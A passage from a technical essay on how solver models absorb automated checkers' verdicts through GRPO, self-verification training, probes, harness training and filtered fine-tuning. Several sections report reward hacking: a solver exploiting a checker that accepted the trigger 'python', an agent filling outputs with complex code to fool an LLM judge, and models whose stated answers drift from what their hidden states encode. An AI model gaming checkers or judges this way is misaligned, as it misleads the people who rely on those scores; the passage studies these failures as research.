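The formula doesn't include the tests themselves, so three tests, three thousand tests or an experienced programmer would produce the same update if they gave the same verdicts on those eight programs. A reward therefore makes the solver more likely to repeat those of its own programs that the checker accepted, whatever the reason, but doesn't copy the checker into the solver. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, also notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker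 accepts, including mistakes.

A solver could in principle get better at writing medians this way without getting better at recognising a wrong one. An earlier article, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), describes fine-tuning in roughly these terms, as turning a planning task into approximate retrieval from memory. Whether a solver also gains some ability to check has to be measured.

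### Standalone accuracy

Standalone accuracy is the share of requests that the solver gets right on its first attempt with no checker present. It is the natural measure of whether the solver has absorbed the standard of correctness, provided the answers are scored by something better than the training checker, such as a much larger hidden test suite. Otherwise it also counts wrong answers that exploit the checker's gaps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that with a fixed, imperfect checker, average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls.

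Zhang measured the difference between the two kinds of score on real test suites, training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks for the same number of steps. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about a hundred per task. Over five repetitions, the reward was 8.37 percentage points higher for the copy with the weak tests. On new tasks, where both copies were scored with the larger kind of suite, that copy was only 0.20 points behind. Almost none of the extra reward reflected a difference in ability, but a developer who looked only at the training curves would have preferred the copy trained with the weak tests.

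Even a real improvement in standalone accuracy doesn't prove absorption, because accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the checker's judgments. The solver may have learned to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method of extracting answers can by itself shift scores on one mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. The solver may also have started writing longer solutions, or its training data may have included the test questions. Zhang cites a case in which random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark because of a bias in how GRPO limits its updates. Those rewards contained no information about correctness, so the gains could not have come from absorbing a checker's judgments.

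A control run can help separate these explanations. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. If the model answers "no", it has to list everything that does follow, and a checker inspects the list. In the control runs, a lottery rewarded these answers instead, with the same average reward at the start of training. The share of valid lists rose under the checker but stayed at its original level under the lottery, which suggests that the verdicts caused the improvement. Some lottery runs soon stopped producing many lists, so part of the comparison rests on few examples. A developer could run the same control on the median solver by shuffling the suite's verdicts among its programs.

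### Self-verification accuracy

Self-verification accuracy is the share of a solver's own answers that it correctly labels as right or wrong. It is meant to detect the estimate of reliability that the solver has absorbed. For example, after the solver writes a median function, someone asks it whether the function is correct and compares its reply with a trustworthy result.

Self-verification accuracy can mislead. A solver that is right 90% of the time and approves everything it writes scores 90%, although its judgments are useless. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The solver that approves everything has a gain of 90 − 90 = 0. If it approved all its correct answers and rejected half of the wrong ones, it would accept 95%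 of its answers, and 90/95, or 94.7%, of those would be correct, for a gain of 4.7 points.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. In two families of Qwen models, they compared versions before and after post-training for reasoning. The post-trained versions solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification. They also became more useful as checkers for models from other families.

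A falling gain can therefore suggest that the solver has absorbed some checking. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model already checks its work while solving, a second check will catch fewer errors, because the errors that remain are ones the model's own checking missed. The phrases are weak evidence, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. To test whether the checking has any effect, a developer could insert an error into a half-finished solution and count how often the solver recovers.

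### Training a solver to judge its own answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another to judge its own solutions. The first copy was rewarded for correct final answers. The second wrote solutions, a rule-based checker compared them with reference answers, and the model then judged whether each solution was right. Its reward depended only on whether its judgment matched the checker's verdict. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would match the checker only half the time. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps.

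The table's solving results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The judging columns give accuracy on solutions written by a separate, small model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

| Model size | Solved: trained to solve | Solved: trained to judge | Length: trained to solve | Length: trained to judge | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
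|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on solving barely changed the smallest model's ability to detect errors and made the middle-sized model worse at it. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to verify. The largest model's results fit that conclusion poorly, since training on solving improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as training on judging did. The smallest model is also a weak test of it, because the training barely improved its solving either. With voting over many sampled answers, its accuracy on one benchmark rose only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

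More surprisingly, models trained to judge solutions, with no reward for solving, ended up about as accurate on average as those trained to solve, and wrote shorter solutions. The largest used about a quarter of the tokens. Accuracy did drop on some tests, and the largest model fell from 18.1% to 11.7% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition for school students. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgment checks its work when it is likely to be wrong and skips needless rechecking. In support, they report that when models were given partial solutions with inserted mistakes, the one trained to judge recovered markedly more often than the one trained to solve.

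This kind of training comes much closer to copying the checker than an ordinary reward does, because it rewards the solver for predicting the checker's verdict. That is fairly safe for mathematics problems with reference answers. With the median suite, though, the solver would be rewarded for calling a function correct even if it crashes on an empty list, and would learn to overlook that case in its own judgments because the suite doesn't test it.

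This result also gives a developer who wants cheap inference a strong reason to put the checking inside the solver. Cutting solution length by three-quarters removes most of g′, the cost of one answer from the trained solver in the earlier example. The result shows why a shared model lets checking leak into the solver, since training the model only as a checker would have changed the solver too.

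Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Solving to Verifying*, trained both abilities at once. Their method, GRPO-Verif, has the model write eight solutions to each problem and then a judgment of each solution. It maximizes

J(solving) + α × J(judging),

where each J is a GRPO objective with its own rewards and α sets the weight of judging, here 0.2. They applied it to a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, using 6,000 training problems. Ordinary GRPO, with no reward for judging, raised average solving accuracy on four benchmarks from 28.1% to 38.4% and self-verification accuracy from 16.2% to 32.9%. GRPO-Verif raised self-verification further, to 37.1%, and left solving at 38.5%.

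The jump from 16.2% to 32.9% may not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that training on solving made a model of the same size worse at judging, because the two studies started from different kinds of model. Chen and colleagues used models that already followed instructions, while Wang and colleagues used a base model, which has no such training. Random guessing would have scored 50% on Wang and colleagues' test, so the initial 16.2% probably means that the model often gave no valid judgment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in the required form.

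GRPO-Verif's self-verification accuracy of 37.1% also may not reflect skill at judging solutions. If each model judged its own solutions, as the description of the test implies, a model that approved everything would have a self-verification accuracy equal to its solving accuracy. For GRPO-Verif that is 38.5%, slightly more than the 37.1% it achieved. The published averages therefore can't show whether the model became better at judging solutions or just more likely to approve them. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions would distinguish the two.

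Training a model jointly on solving and judging may improve its solving if the two objectives alternate. When Chen and colleagues alternated phases of solving and judging, their largest model reached 40.3%, compared with 38.9% for training on solving alone. Mixing both objectives into every step gave 37.2%.

### Signals in the hidden states

A solver may have information about its answer that its stated judgment doesn't reflect. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). They usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

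Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed the hidden states of reasoning models to predict whether their intermediate answers were correct. The AUROC was generally above 0.7 on mathematics and exceeded 0.9 for one model on AIME problems. Stopping the model once the probe was confident enough reduced token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy, so the model had evidently kept working after its hidden states already indicated a correct answer. However, the probes transferred poorly between subjects. In one model, a probe trained on school arithmetic problems scored 0.82 on other problems of that kind and 0.56 on logic questions.

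The signal was much weaker in an ordinary Llama model than in one trained on solutions written by DeepSeek R1. That training was imitation, with no verdicts as rewards, so the comparison is consistent with checking ability passing to a successor through its training data. But the R1-trained model also writes much longer solutions, which could account for some of the difference.

A signal about correctness doesn't have to come from a checker. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models' hidden states after the models had read a question but before they began to answer. In three model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be right better than the models' stated confidence did. A probe can do this by detecting that a topic is obscure or a problem is hard, so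 its success is little evidence that the model can detect a mistake.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested this explanation on logic questions. A probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared. On a second set of questions, simple facts about the question combined with the model's confidence in its own words predicted about as well as the hidden states, so difficulty may account for much of the signal. It doesn't account for all of it, because when given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time, over 73 pairs. A separate language model that read only the visible text did about as well. Kirin also tried several ways of using the signal to improve the model's answers, and none worked.

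To show that a model uses such a signal, researchers have to interfere with it. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an arithmetic game with DeepSeek R1's method. Switching off as few as three attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, stopped the model from verifying its answers. The model had similar components before this training, which suggests that the training partly made use of what was already there.

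Reward can also push a model's statements away from its internal signal. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles rewarded an unproved "yes" whether or not it was true. When this brought more reward than attempting a justified "no", models drifted towards saying "yes" to almost everything. In ten models where this happened, a probe fitted before training still separated true cases from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. A developer who only asked such a model for its opinion would wrongly conclude that it could no longer tell the cases apart.

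Training can make an existing probe unreliable. With its original cutoff, the same probe labelled between 55% and 98% of the false cases as true, because training had moved most of their scores above that cutoff. Training can also change the direction of a signal. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that GRPO substantially rotated the direction separating reasoning from memorization in one model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a case in which long reasoning reduced a linear probe's AUROC to 0.64, while a more flexible probe reached 0.76. A developer comparing a solver before and after training should therefore fit a new probe each time as well as reusing the old one.

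### Agreement with the checker's mistakes

To measure what the solver has learned about its particular checker, a developer needs cases where the checker is wrong. The measure is the share of those cases in which the solver agrees with the checker. Neither standalone accuracy nor self-verification accuracy isolates this if measured against the truth.

For the median suite, the developer could collect 100 functions that pass the suite but crash on an empty list, and 100 correct functions that the suite rejects, perhaps because they return 2.0 where it expects 2. The solver then judges all 200 before and after training. Suppose it calls 30 of the crashing functions correct before training and 75 afterwards. It may have absorbed the suite's gap or become more lenient. If it also starts to reject the correct functions that return 2.0, leniency can't explain the change. A solver that had learned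 only what a median is would disagree with the suite on both sets.

The developer can apply the same idea to the solver's programs by counting how many pass the training suite but fail a better one. Exploitation of a checker is usually discovered this way. In one experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), summarized in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python". After training against it, the solver answered only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% after training against an accurate checker. Random mistakes do far less harm because the solver can't learn to cause them. In another study in the survey, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards.

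A solver can also learn to exploit the quirks of a learned judge. During reinforcement learning for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and caused false passes. Adding a style check stopped this. A solver's skill at fooling one judge may not work on another, so a large drop in its score when the judge changes is a further sign that it has absorbed the first judge's quirks.

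All of these comparisons need a baseline from before training. In the experiment with the weak test suites, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that passed the weak tests and failed the stronger ones, and judged about 48% to be actually wrong. (Most of the rest failed because of faults in the stronger tests or their time limits.) The share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made most of the same characteristic errors. Without that baseline, the errors could be mistaken for evidence that the solver had learned to exploit its tests. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model already made and did not introduce new ones. The runs were short and the models small, so longer training might still have taught the solver to exploit the tests.

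The measure also depends on someone having found the checker's mistakes. Before any training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both suites on them. The tasks where the weak suite made the most mistakes on these programs were largely the ones where it later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This test takes little compute for a developer who has a second, stronger suite. If both suites omit a case, such as the empty list, the developer can't tell whether the solver is right about that case or only agrees with the checker.

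## Frozen solvers

Freezing the solver is the simplest of the five designs. The system around the model can still improve, because a program can feed the results of earlier attempts back to the model as text.

When a median function fails its tests, this program adds the test report to the prompt and asks the model for another attempt. If the new version passes, the program stores it with its score in an archive and can later copy it into a prompt as a starting point. If someone deletes the archive, the model will make the old mistake as often as it did before.

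### A fixed model and a set of critics

The LLM-Modulo framework, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this loop to planning. A language model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Some critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. Others judge style and can themselves be language models. A critic may report only that the plan fails, or it may point out one fault, list every fault or suggest a repair. A controller merges the replies into a new prompt, and the loop continues until every correctness critic accepts the plan. People help build the critics once for each kind of problem, but they don't guide the model through individual plans, partly because someone who knows the answer can give it away in the hints.

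In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop on four kinds of scheduling problem, with a limit of ten rounds. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 56.1% to 83.3%. On trips through several cities, GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.4% to 40% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 39.4% to 47%. The models' weights never changed, and every plan the system returned had passed all the critics.

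The hardest trips show how much the loop depends on its solver. Out of 200 ten-city trips, GPT-4o planned none correctly by itself and six with the critics' help. GPT-4o is now long out of date, and a current model would do much better, but the loop would still find only the plans that its solver proposes. The soundness guarantee requires no training, but requests go unanswered when the solver proposes no plan that the critics accept.

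### Archives of scored programs

Many research problems always leave room for a better answer, so the checker returns a score and the loop keeps going, whereas a planner can stop at the first acceptable plan. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator. It surpassed the best known results on several important problems. The system stores the model's programs with their scores, and each new prompt contains some of the best programs so far and an instruction to write a better one. The system also divides the stored programs into "islands" that develop separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the search.

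Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method with stronger models and more elaborate rules for choosing what goes into each prompt. It improved a result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a 1955 question about splitting a set of whole numbers into two halves. The best human construction had proved an upper bound of 0.380927 on the problem's constant, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924.

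Searches of this kind can be cheap. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, to study how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold if no three rows and three columns may meet only in ones. They found the exact answer for three grid sizes for the first time and established a lower bound for 41 others. The solvers were commercial models from Google and Anthropic. Each grid size took a few hundred attempts and cost between $15 and $30.

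### The case for training the solver

In all these systems, anything learned during the search has to fit into a prompt. A long search produces far more results than a prompt can hold, and including more of them doesn't reliably help. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, gave a frozen model more examples of earlier programs and saw no considerable improvement, so they trained the model on the evaluator's scores.

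Surina and colleagues' method, EvoTune, alternates between searching for programs and training the model that writes them. It pairs programs written for the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher score. They tested it on three optimization problems with three small models, averaging over ten runs, and compared it with a FunSearch-style search that keeps the model frozen. After 22,400 programs, the 50 best bin-packing programs from a frozen Llama model had an average gap from the optimum of 4.35, compared with 3.73 for the trained version. Training helped with every model and problem, although on the travelling salesman problem it reduced the same Llama model's gap only from 2.565 to 2.554.

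Both versions wrote the same number of programs, but EvoTune also used computation for training. Surina and colleagues acknowledge this but don't measure the trade-off. Their bin-packing results allow a rough comparison. The trained Llama model had reached 4.11 after 16,000 programs, already better than the frozen model's result after 22,400. Training was therefore worthwhile if it used less computation than writing and scoring the other 6,400 programs.

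ThetaEvolve (2025) combines an archive of programs with an eight-billion-parameter solver that can optionally be trained by reinforcement learning. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with those of frozen models on a problem where the aim is to certify the lowest possible upper bound. ThetaEvolve reached 1.50681, while a frozen model with 120 billion parameters reached 1.50719 under OpenEvolve, so training made up for a fifteenfold difference in size. The comparison favors training, however, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of the larger model's attempts were cut off. AlphaEvolve, with frozen Gemini models, had already reached 1.50317. ThetaEvolve beat that only by starting from AlphaEvolve's own solution, which it improved to 1.50314.

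Yuksekgonul and colleagues make the strongest case for unfreezing with their own method, TTT-Discover. It trains the solver on a single problem while trying to solve it. Each run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts, or 25,600 in total, at a cost of around $500 per problem. Only the best solution matters, so the training strongly favours the highest scores. Before some corrections, an attempt with reward R counts in proportion to

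e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting point).

A larger β concentrates the update on the best few attempts, and the method adjusts β during the search. An archive supplies earlier solutions as starting points.

On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover lowered the bound to 0.380876. The same model, frozen, reached 0.380906 with 25,600 independent attempts, also beating AlphaEvolve's figure. The difference was much larger on TriMul, a programming task where the aim is to make a calculation run as fast as possible on a graphics chip. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched training and the archive on and off separately, with the same number of attempts each time. The table gives the best program's running time in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

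| | Without archive | With archive |
|---|---|---|
| Solver frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Solver trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The archive alone cut the running time by about 60%, while training alone achieved almost nothing. Adding training to the archive cut the remaining time by 42%, enough to beat the best human entry. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain. A developer who used a good archive with a frozen solver would still get most of the improvement, but would not beat the best human entry.

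In this kind of training, developers unfreeze the solver to get better answers, and they would still have that reason if inference took no compute. The break-even formula favors training that saves compute over many requests, but here the solver trains on one problem that needs solving only once. The developer can discard the adapted weights after the run. The checker scores every attempt, including the winning one, so the solver absorbs a great deal about the problem without displacing the checker.

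### Training a second model to direct the solver

If the aim is a better search, it may make more sense to train a model other than the solver. In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) keep the solver frozen and train another model, the proposer, to write the solver's harness, which is everything around the solver that governs how it works. The proposer can rewrite the solver's instructions, add written procedures and Python tools, insert code that runs between the solver's steps (for instance, to restart a stalled search), and set limits on its length.

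In each of 20 rounds, the standard version of the proposer writes 32 harnesses. The frozen solver makes one run under each and may call the checker up to 20 times per run. The basic reward for a harness is the share of the remaining gap that its run closes:

g = (s − b) / (u − b),

where s is the run's best score, b is the best score from earlier rounds and u is a published reference score. If the best score so far is 2.0 and the reference is 2.6, a run that reaches 2.3 has closed half the gap and earns about 0.5. Large gains earn slightly less than the formula gives, and an invalid harness earns −1. Reinforcement learning then updates the proposer. The checker's verdicts still train a model in this design, though not the model that writes the answers.

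Ma and colleagues tested HarnessTTT on fourteen tasks, including mathematical constructions, programming contests, computer systems, the TriMul program, an astrodynamics problem and denoising biological data. On eleven of them, they compared it with OpenEvolve using the same frozen nine-billion-parameter solver, and HarnessTTT did better on all eleven. In the task of packing 26 circles into a square, the sum of the radii rose from 1.17 to 2.64, matching the results of systems that train their solvers.

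Much of this improvement came from training the proposer. On a problem about matrices with large determinants, the solver scored 0.361 with its initial harness, 0.517 after an untrained model revised the harness, and 0.921 with a trained proposer. Training the proposer beat untrained revision on eleven of thirteen tasks.

Ma and colleagues also compared training the proposer with training the solver on two mathematical tasks. Each method had 16 runs per round. Proposer training used eight to write harnesses and eight to try them out, while solver training used all 16 on the solver, under a fixed harness. After 128 runs, on a scale where the best final result is about 1, the trained proposer had reached 1.00 on the Erdős problem and 0.90 on the second problem. The trained solver's score was too low to appear on the graph for the Erdős problem and had reached 0.26 on the second, although the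 solver was allowed twice as many calls to the checker.

This is good evidence that training a harness is better than training a solver when attempts are scarce. It is weaker evidence about large budgets, because the comparison ended after 320 runs, one-eightieth of the number TTT-Discover uses, and a solver may need thousands of attempts before training helps. On the second problem, TTT-Discover had reached 0.947 with a trained solver of similar size, compared with 0.934 for HarnessTTT at its full budget. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger starting program. That may not be the whole explanation, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their mathematical searches started from random constructions.

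Another advantage of a harness over trained weights is that it can be moved to a different solver. Ma and colleagues gave their learned harnesses to GPT-5.5 and continued the search. The results matched or exceeded the best reported ones on nine of the fourteen tasks, or seven of twelve without the two tasks they mark as doubtful. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model, so it might have done well with any harness. A second experiment addresses this by comparing the initial and learned harnesses on five other models. The learned harness raised every model's average score, by 1.2 to 13.4 points. The model that used the harness's tools most often gained the most. Each model had only one search per harness, so the individual figures are rough.

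### Strategy from a small model, code from a large one

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, describes Guidance-TTT, which gives the second model a narrower job. A small guidance model reads a summary of an earlier solution and suggests in ordinary language how to change it. A large frozen solver then rewrites the program accordingly. Only the guidance model learns from the scores.

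On a task of packing irregular pieces, the full system scored 91.89 out of 100, compared with 84.85 when the guidance model was frozen too. On TriMul, training the guidance model made much less difference, reducing the running time from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds. Jiang and colleagues also trained the small model to write complete programs by itself, and it scored only 41.63 on the packing task. They take this as evidence for training the small model to produce strategy instead of solutions. But this comparison also removes the large solver, and with it most of the system's programming ability.

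A fairer comparison uses the same 120-billion-parameter solver in both systems. The solver scored 83.19 on the packing task when it was frozen and directed by a small trained model, and 83.72 when it was trained directly with TTT-Discover. The frozen version cost about $120 and the directly trained one $283.

Guidance-TTT cost less overall than TTT-Discover because it made fewer attempts. It made 3,840 at about three cents each, while TTT-Discover made 25,600 at about one cent each. These unit costs are only approximate because the two runs used different hardware and services, but freezing the large model doesn't seem to have made each attempt cheaper. Nobody has reported how TTT-Discover would have scored if it had stopped at 3,840 attempts.

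### Where the learning collects

Freezing protects the weights, and a developer can confirm this by comparing the weight file with a stored copy. Clearing the archive, notes and tools restores the original solver exactly, so its standalone accuracy and self-verification accuracy will be the same as before, apart from random variation. But users get the solver together with its harness, and a developer who measures only the bare solver will miss everything the harness has absorbed.

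The harness around a frozen solver can take over most of the checker's work. In a HarnessTTT search with a larger solver, the proposer wrote a Python tool for circle packing, packing_feasibility. It takes the circles' centres, computes radii that fit without overlapping, and returns the sum of the radii, which is what the official checker scores. Under the harness's instructions, the solver must use the tool before every official evaluation and submit a layout only if it is valid and beats the best so far. The solver had five official evaluations per run but could use the tool freely, so most of the checking moved to the tool. On the Erdős problem, the proposer wrote two tools that compute the official score in advance.

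The effect is similar to absorption into weights, since the system calls the outside checker less often. The important difference is that a reviewer can read and correct the tool, as with a test suite. How much a tool takes from the checker also depends on what the tool's author saw. If a model writes a tool for median functions from the task description, it may well include the empty-list case that the test suite omits. A tool based on the suite's failure reports would probably omit it too.

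The proposer's weights are harder to inspect. Training changes them in response to the checker's scores, which could lead the proposer to favour harnesses that exploit the checker's mistakes. In HarnessTTT, the developer can at least discard the proposer after the search, because the finished harness works without it. Guidance-TTT needs its guidance model throughout the search, but not to run the final program.

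Learning in the context is the easiest kind to remove and the least dependable. In one round examined by Ma and colleagues, an untrained model had given the solver a new tool and written advice, but the solver used its whole budget on a single starting point and finished with a worse score than it started with. Jiang and colleagues found that showing the guidance model two earlier solutions instead of one lowered the packing score from 91.89 to 82.12 but improved the TriMul program. A developer therefore can't assume that everything in an archive has been learned, or that a solver will use it well.

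Freezing also doesn't prevent a search from finding programs that satisfy the checker but fail elsewhere. One Guidance-TTT search used a frozen 120-billion-parameter solver to produce a program for the Lasso, a statistical method. In new tests, the program failed on two of four real datasets. The checker's scores had not changed the solver's weights, but the search had kept whichever programs scored best. Ma and colleagues try to limit this problem by hiding the checker's code from generated tools and testing each tool before use, but they say these controls are not a verified guarantee.

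### Skills from earlier training

A solver may have absorbed a good deal of checking before the developer froze it. Most current reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning against automatic checkers. Freezing such a model preserves whatever checking ability it has, along with any habits it picked up from those checkers.

The proposer wrote the packing_feasibility tool, for example, in the first round, before any of the checker's scores had changed the proposer's weights, and it couldn't see the checker's code. It must have relied on the task materials and on what it already knew about geometry and programming. Much older models could do something similar. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for their scheduling problems from a description of each task, and these critics, with small corrections, worked as well as the ones supplied with the benchmarks.

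A developer who wants a solver with little ability to check its own work would therefore have to freeze it much earlier, before training on verifiable rewards, and would lose most of the solver's skill as well. For most purposes, a more realistic aim is to keep the solver from learning about one particular checker, such as a company's private test suite. A freeze can do this if the suite didn't contribute to the model's earlier training.

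### What the next version inherits

Freezing a solver fixes only one version of the model. Every search leaves an archive of scored programs, which is close to ideal training data and can remain available for many later versions. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues recommended fine-tuning the solver on plans accepted by sound critics, which they said would make a better set of examples.

An archive of scored programs can undo the effect of freezing a solver. Each time EvoTune trains, it starts again from the original model and uses programs from all stages of the search so far. A developer who has kept a solver frozen for a year and stored every scored program could do the same in one training run, and the new model would learn from a year of the checker's scores.

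Some developers already train models on search records. The Finch models, which Ma and colleagues use for comparison, learned from the histories of evolutionary searches. The nine-billion-parameter Finch model outperformed a general Qwen model of the same size on ten of eleven tasks when OpenEvolve directed both. In circle packing, Finch scored 1.94, compared with 1.17 for Qwen. Training moved the benefit of the earlier searches from an archive into Finch's weights, so the model can use their discoveries on new problems.

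A freeze lasts only if it covers the archive of scored programs as well as the model. The developer would need to delete those programs or keep them out of every later training set, and track where copies go. Accepted programs end up in products and public code with no label showing that a checker selected them, so a later model may train on them even if everyone involved meant to respect the freeze.

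### When a developer would keep the solver frozen

Many developers keep their solvers frozen because they have no choice. Bhan and colleagues rented commercial models and couldn't have trained the weights. They also had little reason to, since they spent $30 or less per problem and a TTT-Discover run costs more than sixteen times as much. Even a developer with full access to a model may prefer to keep it frozen for a problem that comes up once, because setting up a training run takes skilled work and running a few hundred extra attempts does not.

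Frequent model releases are another reason to freeze the solver. A harness or an archive can move to a new model the same day, but weights trained for the old solver are of no direct use to its replacement. If a better solver arrives every few months, a developer may gain more by switching than by training the old one. In Guidance-TTT, replacing the 120-billion-parameter solver with a stronger frozen model raised the packing score from 83.19 to 91.89, while the frozen and trained versions of the weaker solver differed by only half a point. Frequent releases also mean that each frozen solver is kept only until the next one replaces it, and the developer usually has no say in what the replacement was trained on.

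Developers are least likely to keep a solver frozen in a service that handles many similar requests. A harness improves the answers, but its instructions, tool calls and repeated attempts add to the cost of every request. With enough requests, training the solver is cheaper, and past requests provide the training data. The companies that own the strongest models are best able to keep them frozen, but they also have the most to gain from updating them, because they can train them and have the most requests over which to spread the cost.

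## Withholding the checker's verdicts from training

Companies can keep improving a solver without training it on the checker's verdicts. The solver learns from other sources, such as worked examples or a different set of tests, and the checker judges only the results. Developers who say they withhold verdicts may be following one of four practices, which differ greatly in how much of the checker's judgment reaches the solver.

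Suppose the developer of the median solver has a private test suite. The developer could keep it out of training and use it only as a release gate, to accept or reject finished programs or finished versions of the solver. The developer could also train the solver on a public suite and use the private one to measure the result. A less strict design lets the solver read the private suite's reports during training and revise its programs, but bases the reward on something else. Or the developer could use the private suite only to filter the training data, keeping the programs that pass.

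### Filtering is training on verdicts

Although filtered training uses no explicit reward, Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, proved that it pursues nearly the same objective as reward training. Let p be the probability that the solver's answer to a request is one the checker accepts. The solver writes answers until a set number have passed, and the developer trains it to imitate those. The average update is then the average of ∇log π(y) over the accepted answers, which equals

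∇log p.

The pass rate p is the sum of π(y) over the answers the checker would accept, so ∇log p is the sum of ∇π(y) over those answers, divided by p. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇log π(y), each accepted answer contributes ∇log π(y) with weight π(y)/p, which is its probability among the accepted answers. Imitating accepted answers therefore adjusts the solver's parameters to raise log p. This holds even when the checker is wrong, because p includes wrongly accepted answers.

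Reward training raises a different function of the pass rate p. REINFORCE, the simplest method, raises p itself, and an idealized GRPO raises 2 arcsin √p. The choice of function affects how strongly training pushes on each request. When the solver gets a request right one time in twenty, this kind of filtering pushes 20 times as strongly as REINFORCE, and GRPO pushes about 4.6 times as strongly. When the solver gets a request right nine times in ten, those figures fall to 1.1 and 3.3.

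The equivalence is looser when developers draw all their samples from the original solver before training starts, as many do. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that imitating the filtered set in this case maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound loosens as the solver diverges from the original, so training follows the verdicts less closely.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. The experiment trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on counting problems, each with a single whole-number answer, using the same automatic checker as a filter in some runs and as a reward in others. In the filter runs, the original model wrote 192 answers to each problem, and the new model learned from the correct ones. In the reward runs, GRPO drew 64 fresh answers at each of 300 steps. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged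 over three runs except for the untrained model. The selected problems are the 73 of the 100 mixed problems that the original model solved sometimes but not always.

| Use of the checker | Mixed problems | Selected problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Filter, one round | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Filter, three rounds | not tested | 70.1% |
| Reward (GRPO) | 78.8% | 77.8% |

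One round of filtering barely changed the model's accuracy, possibly in part because the filter kept mostly answers to easy problems. Only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers in the mixed set came from hard problems. Filtering also discards wrong answers, which GRPO also learns from. When Chaudhry repeated the filtering three times, sampling from the latest model each time, this recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points that separated one-round filtering from GRPO. GRPO's gains depended on the verdicts. In single runs, a random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and a reward for stating an answer in the required form lowered it to 63.7%.

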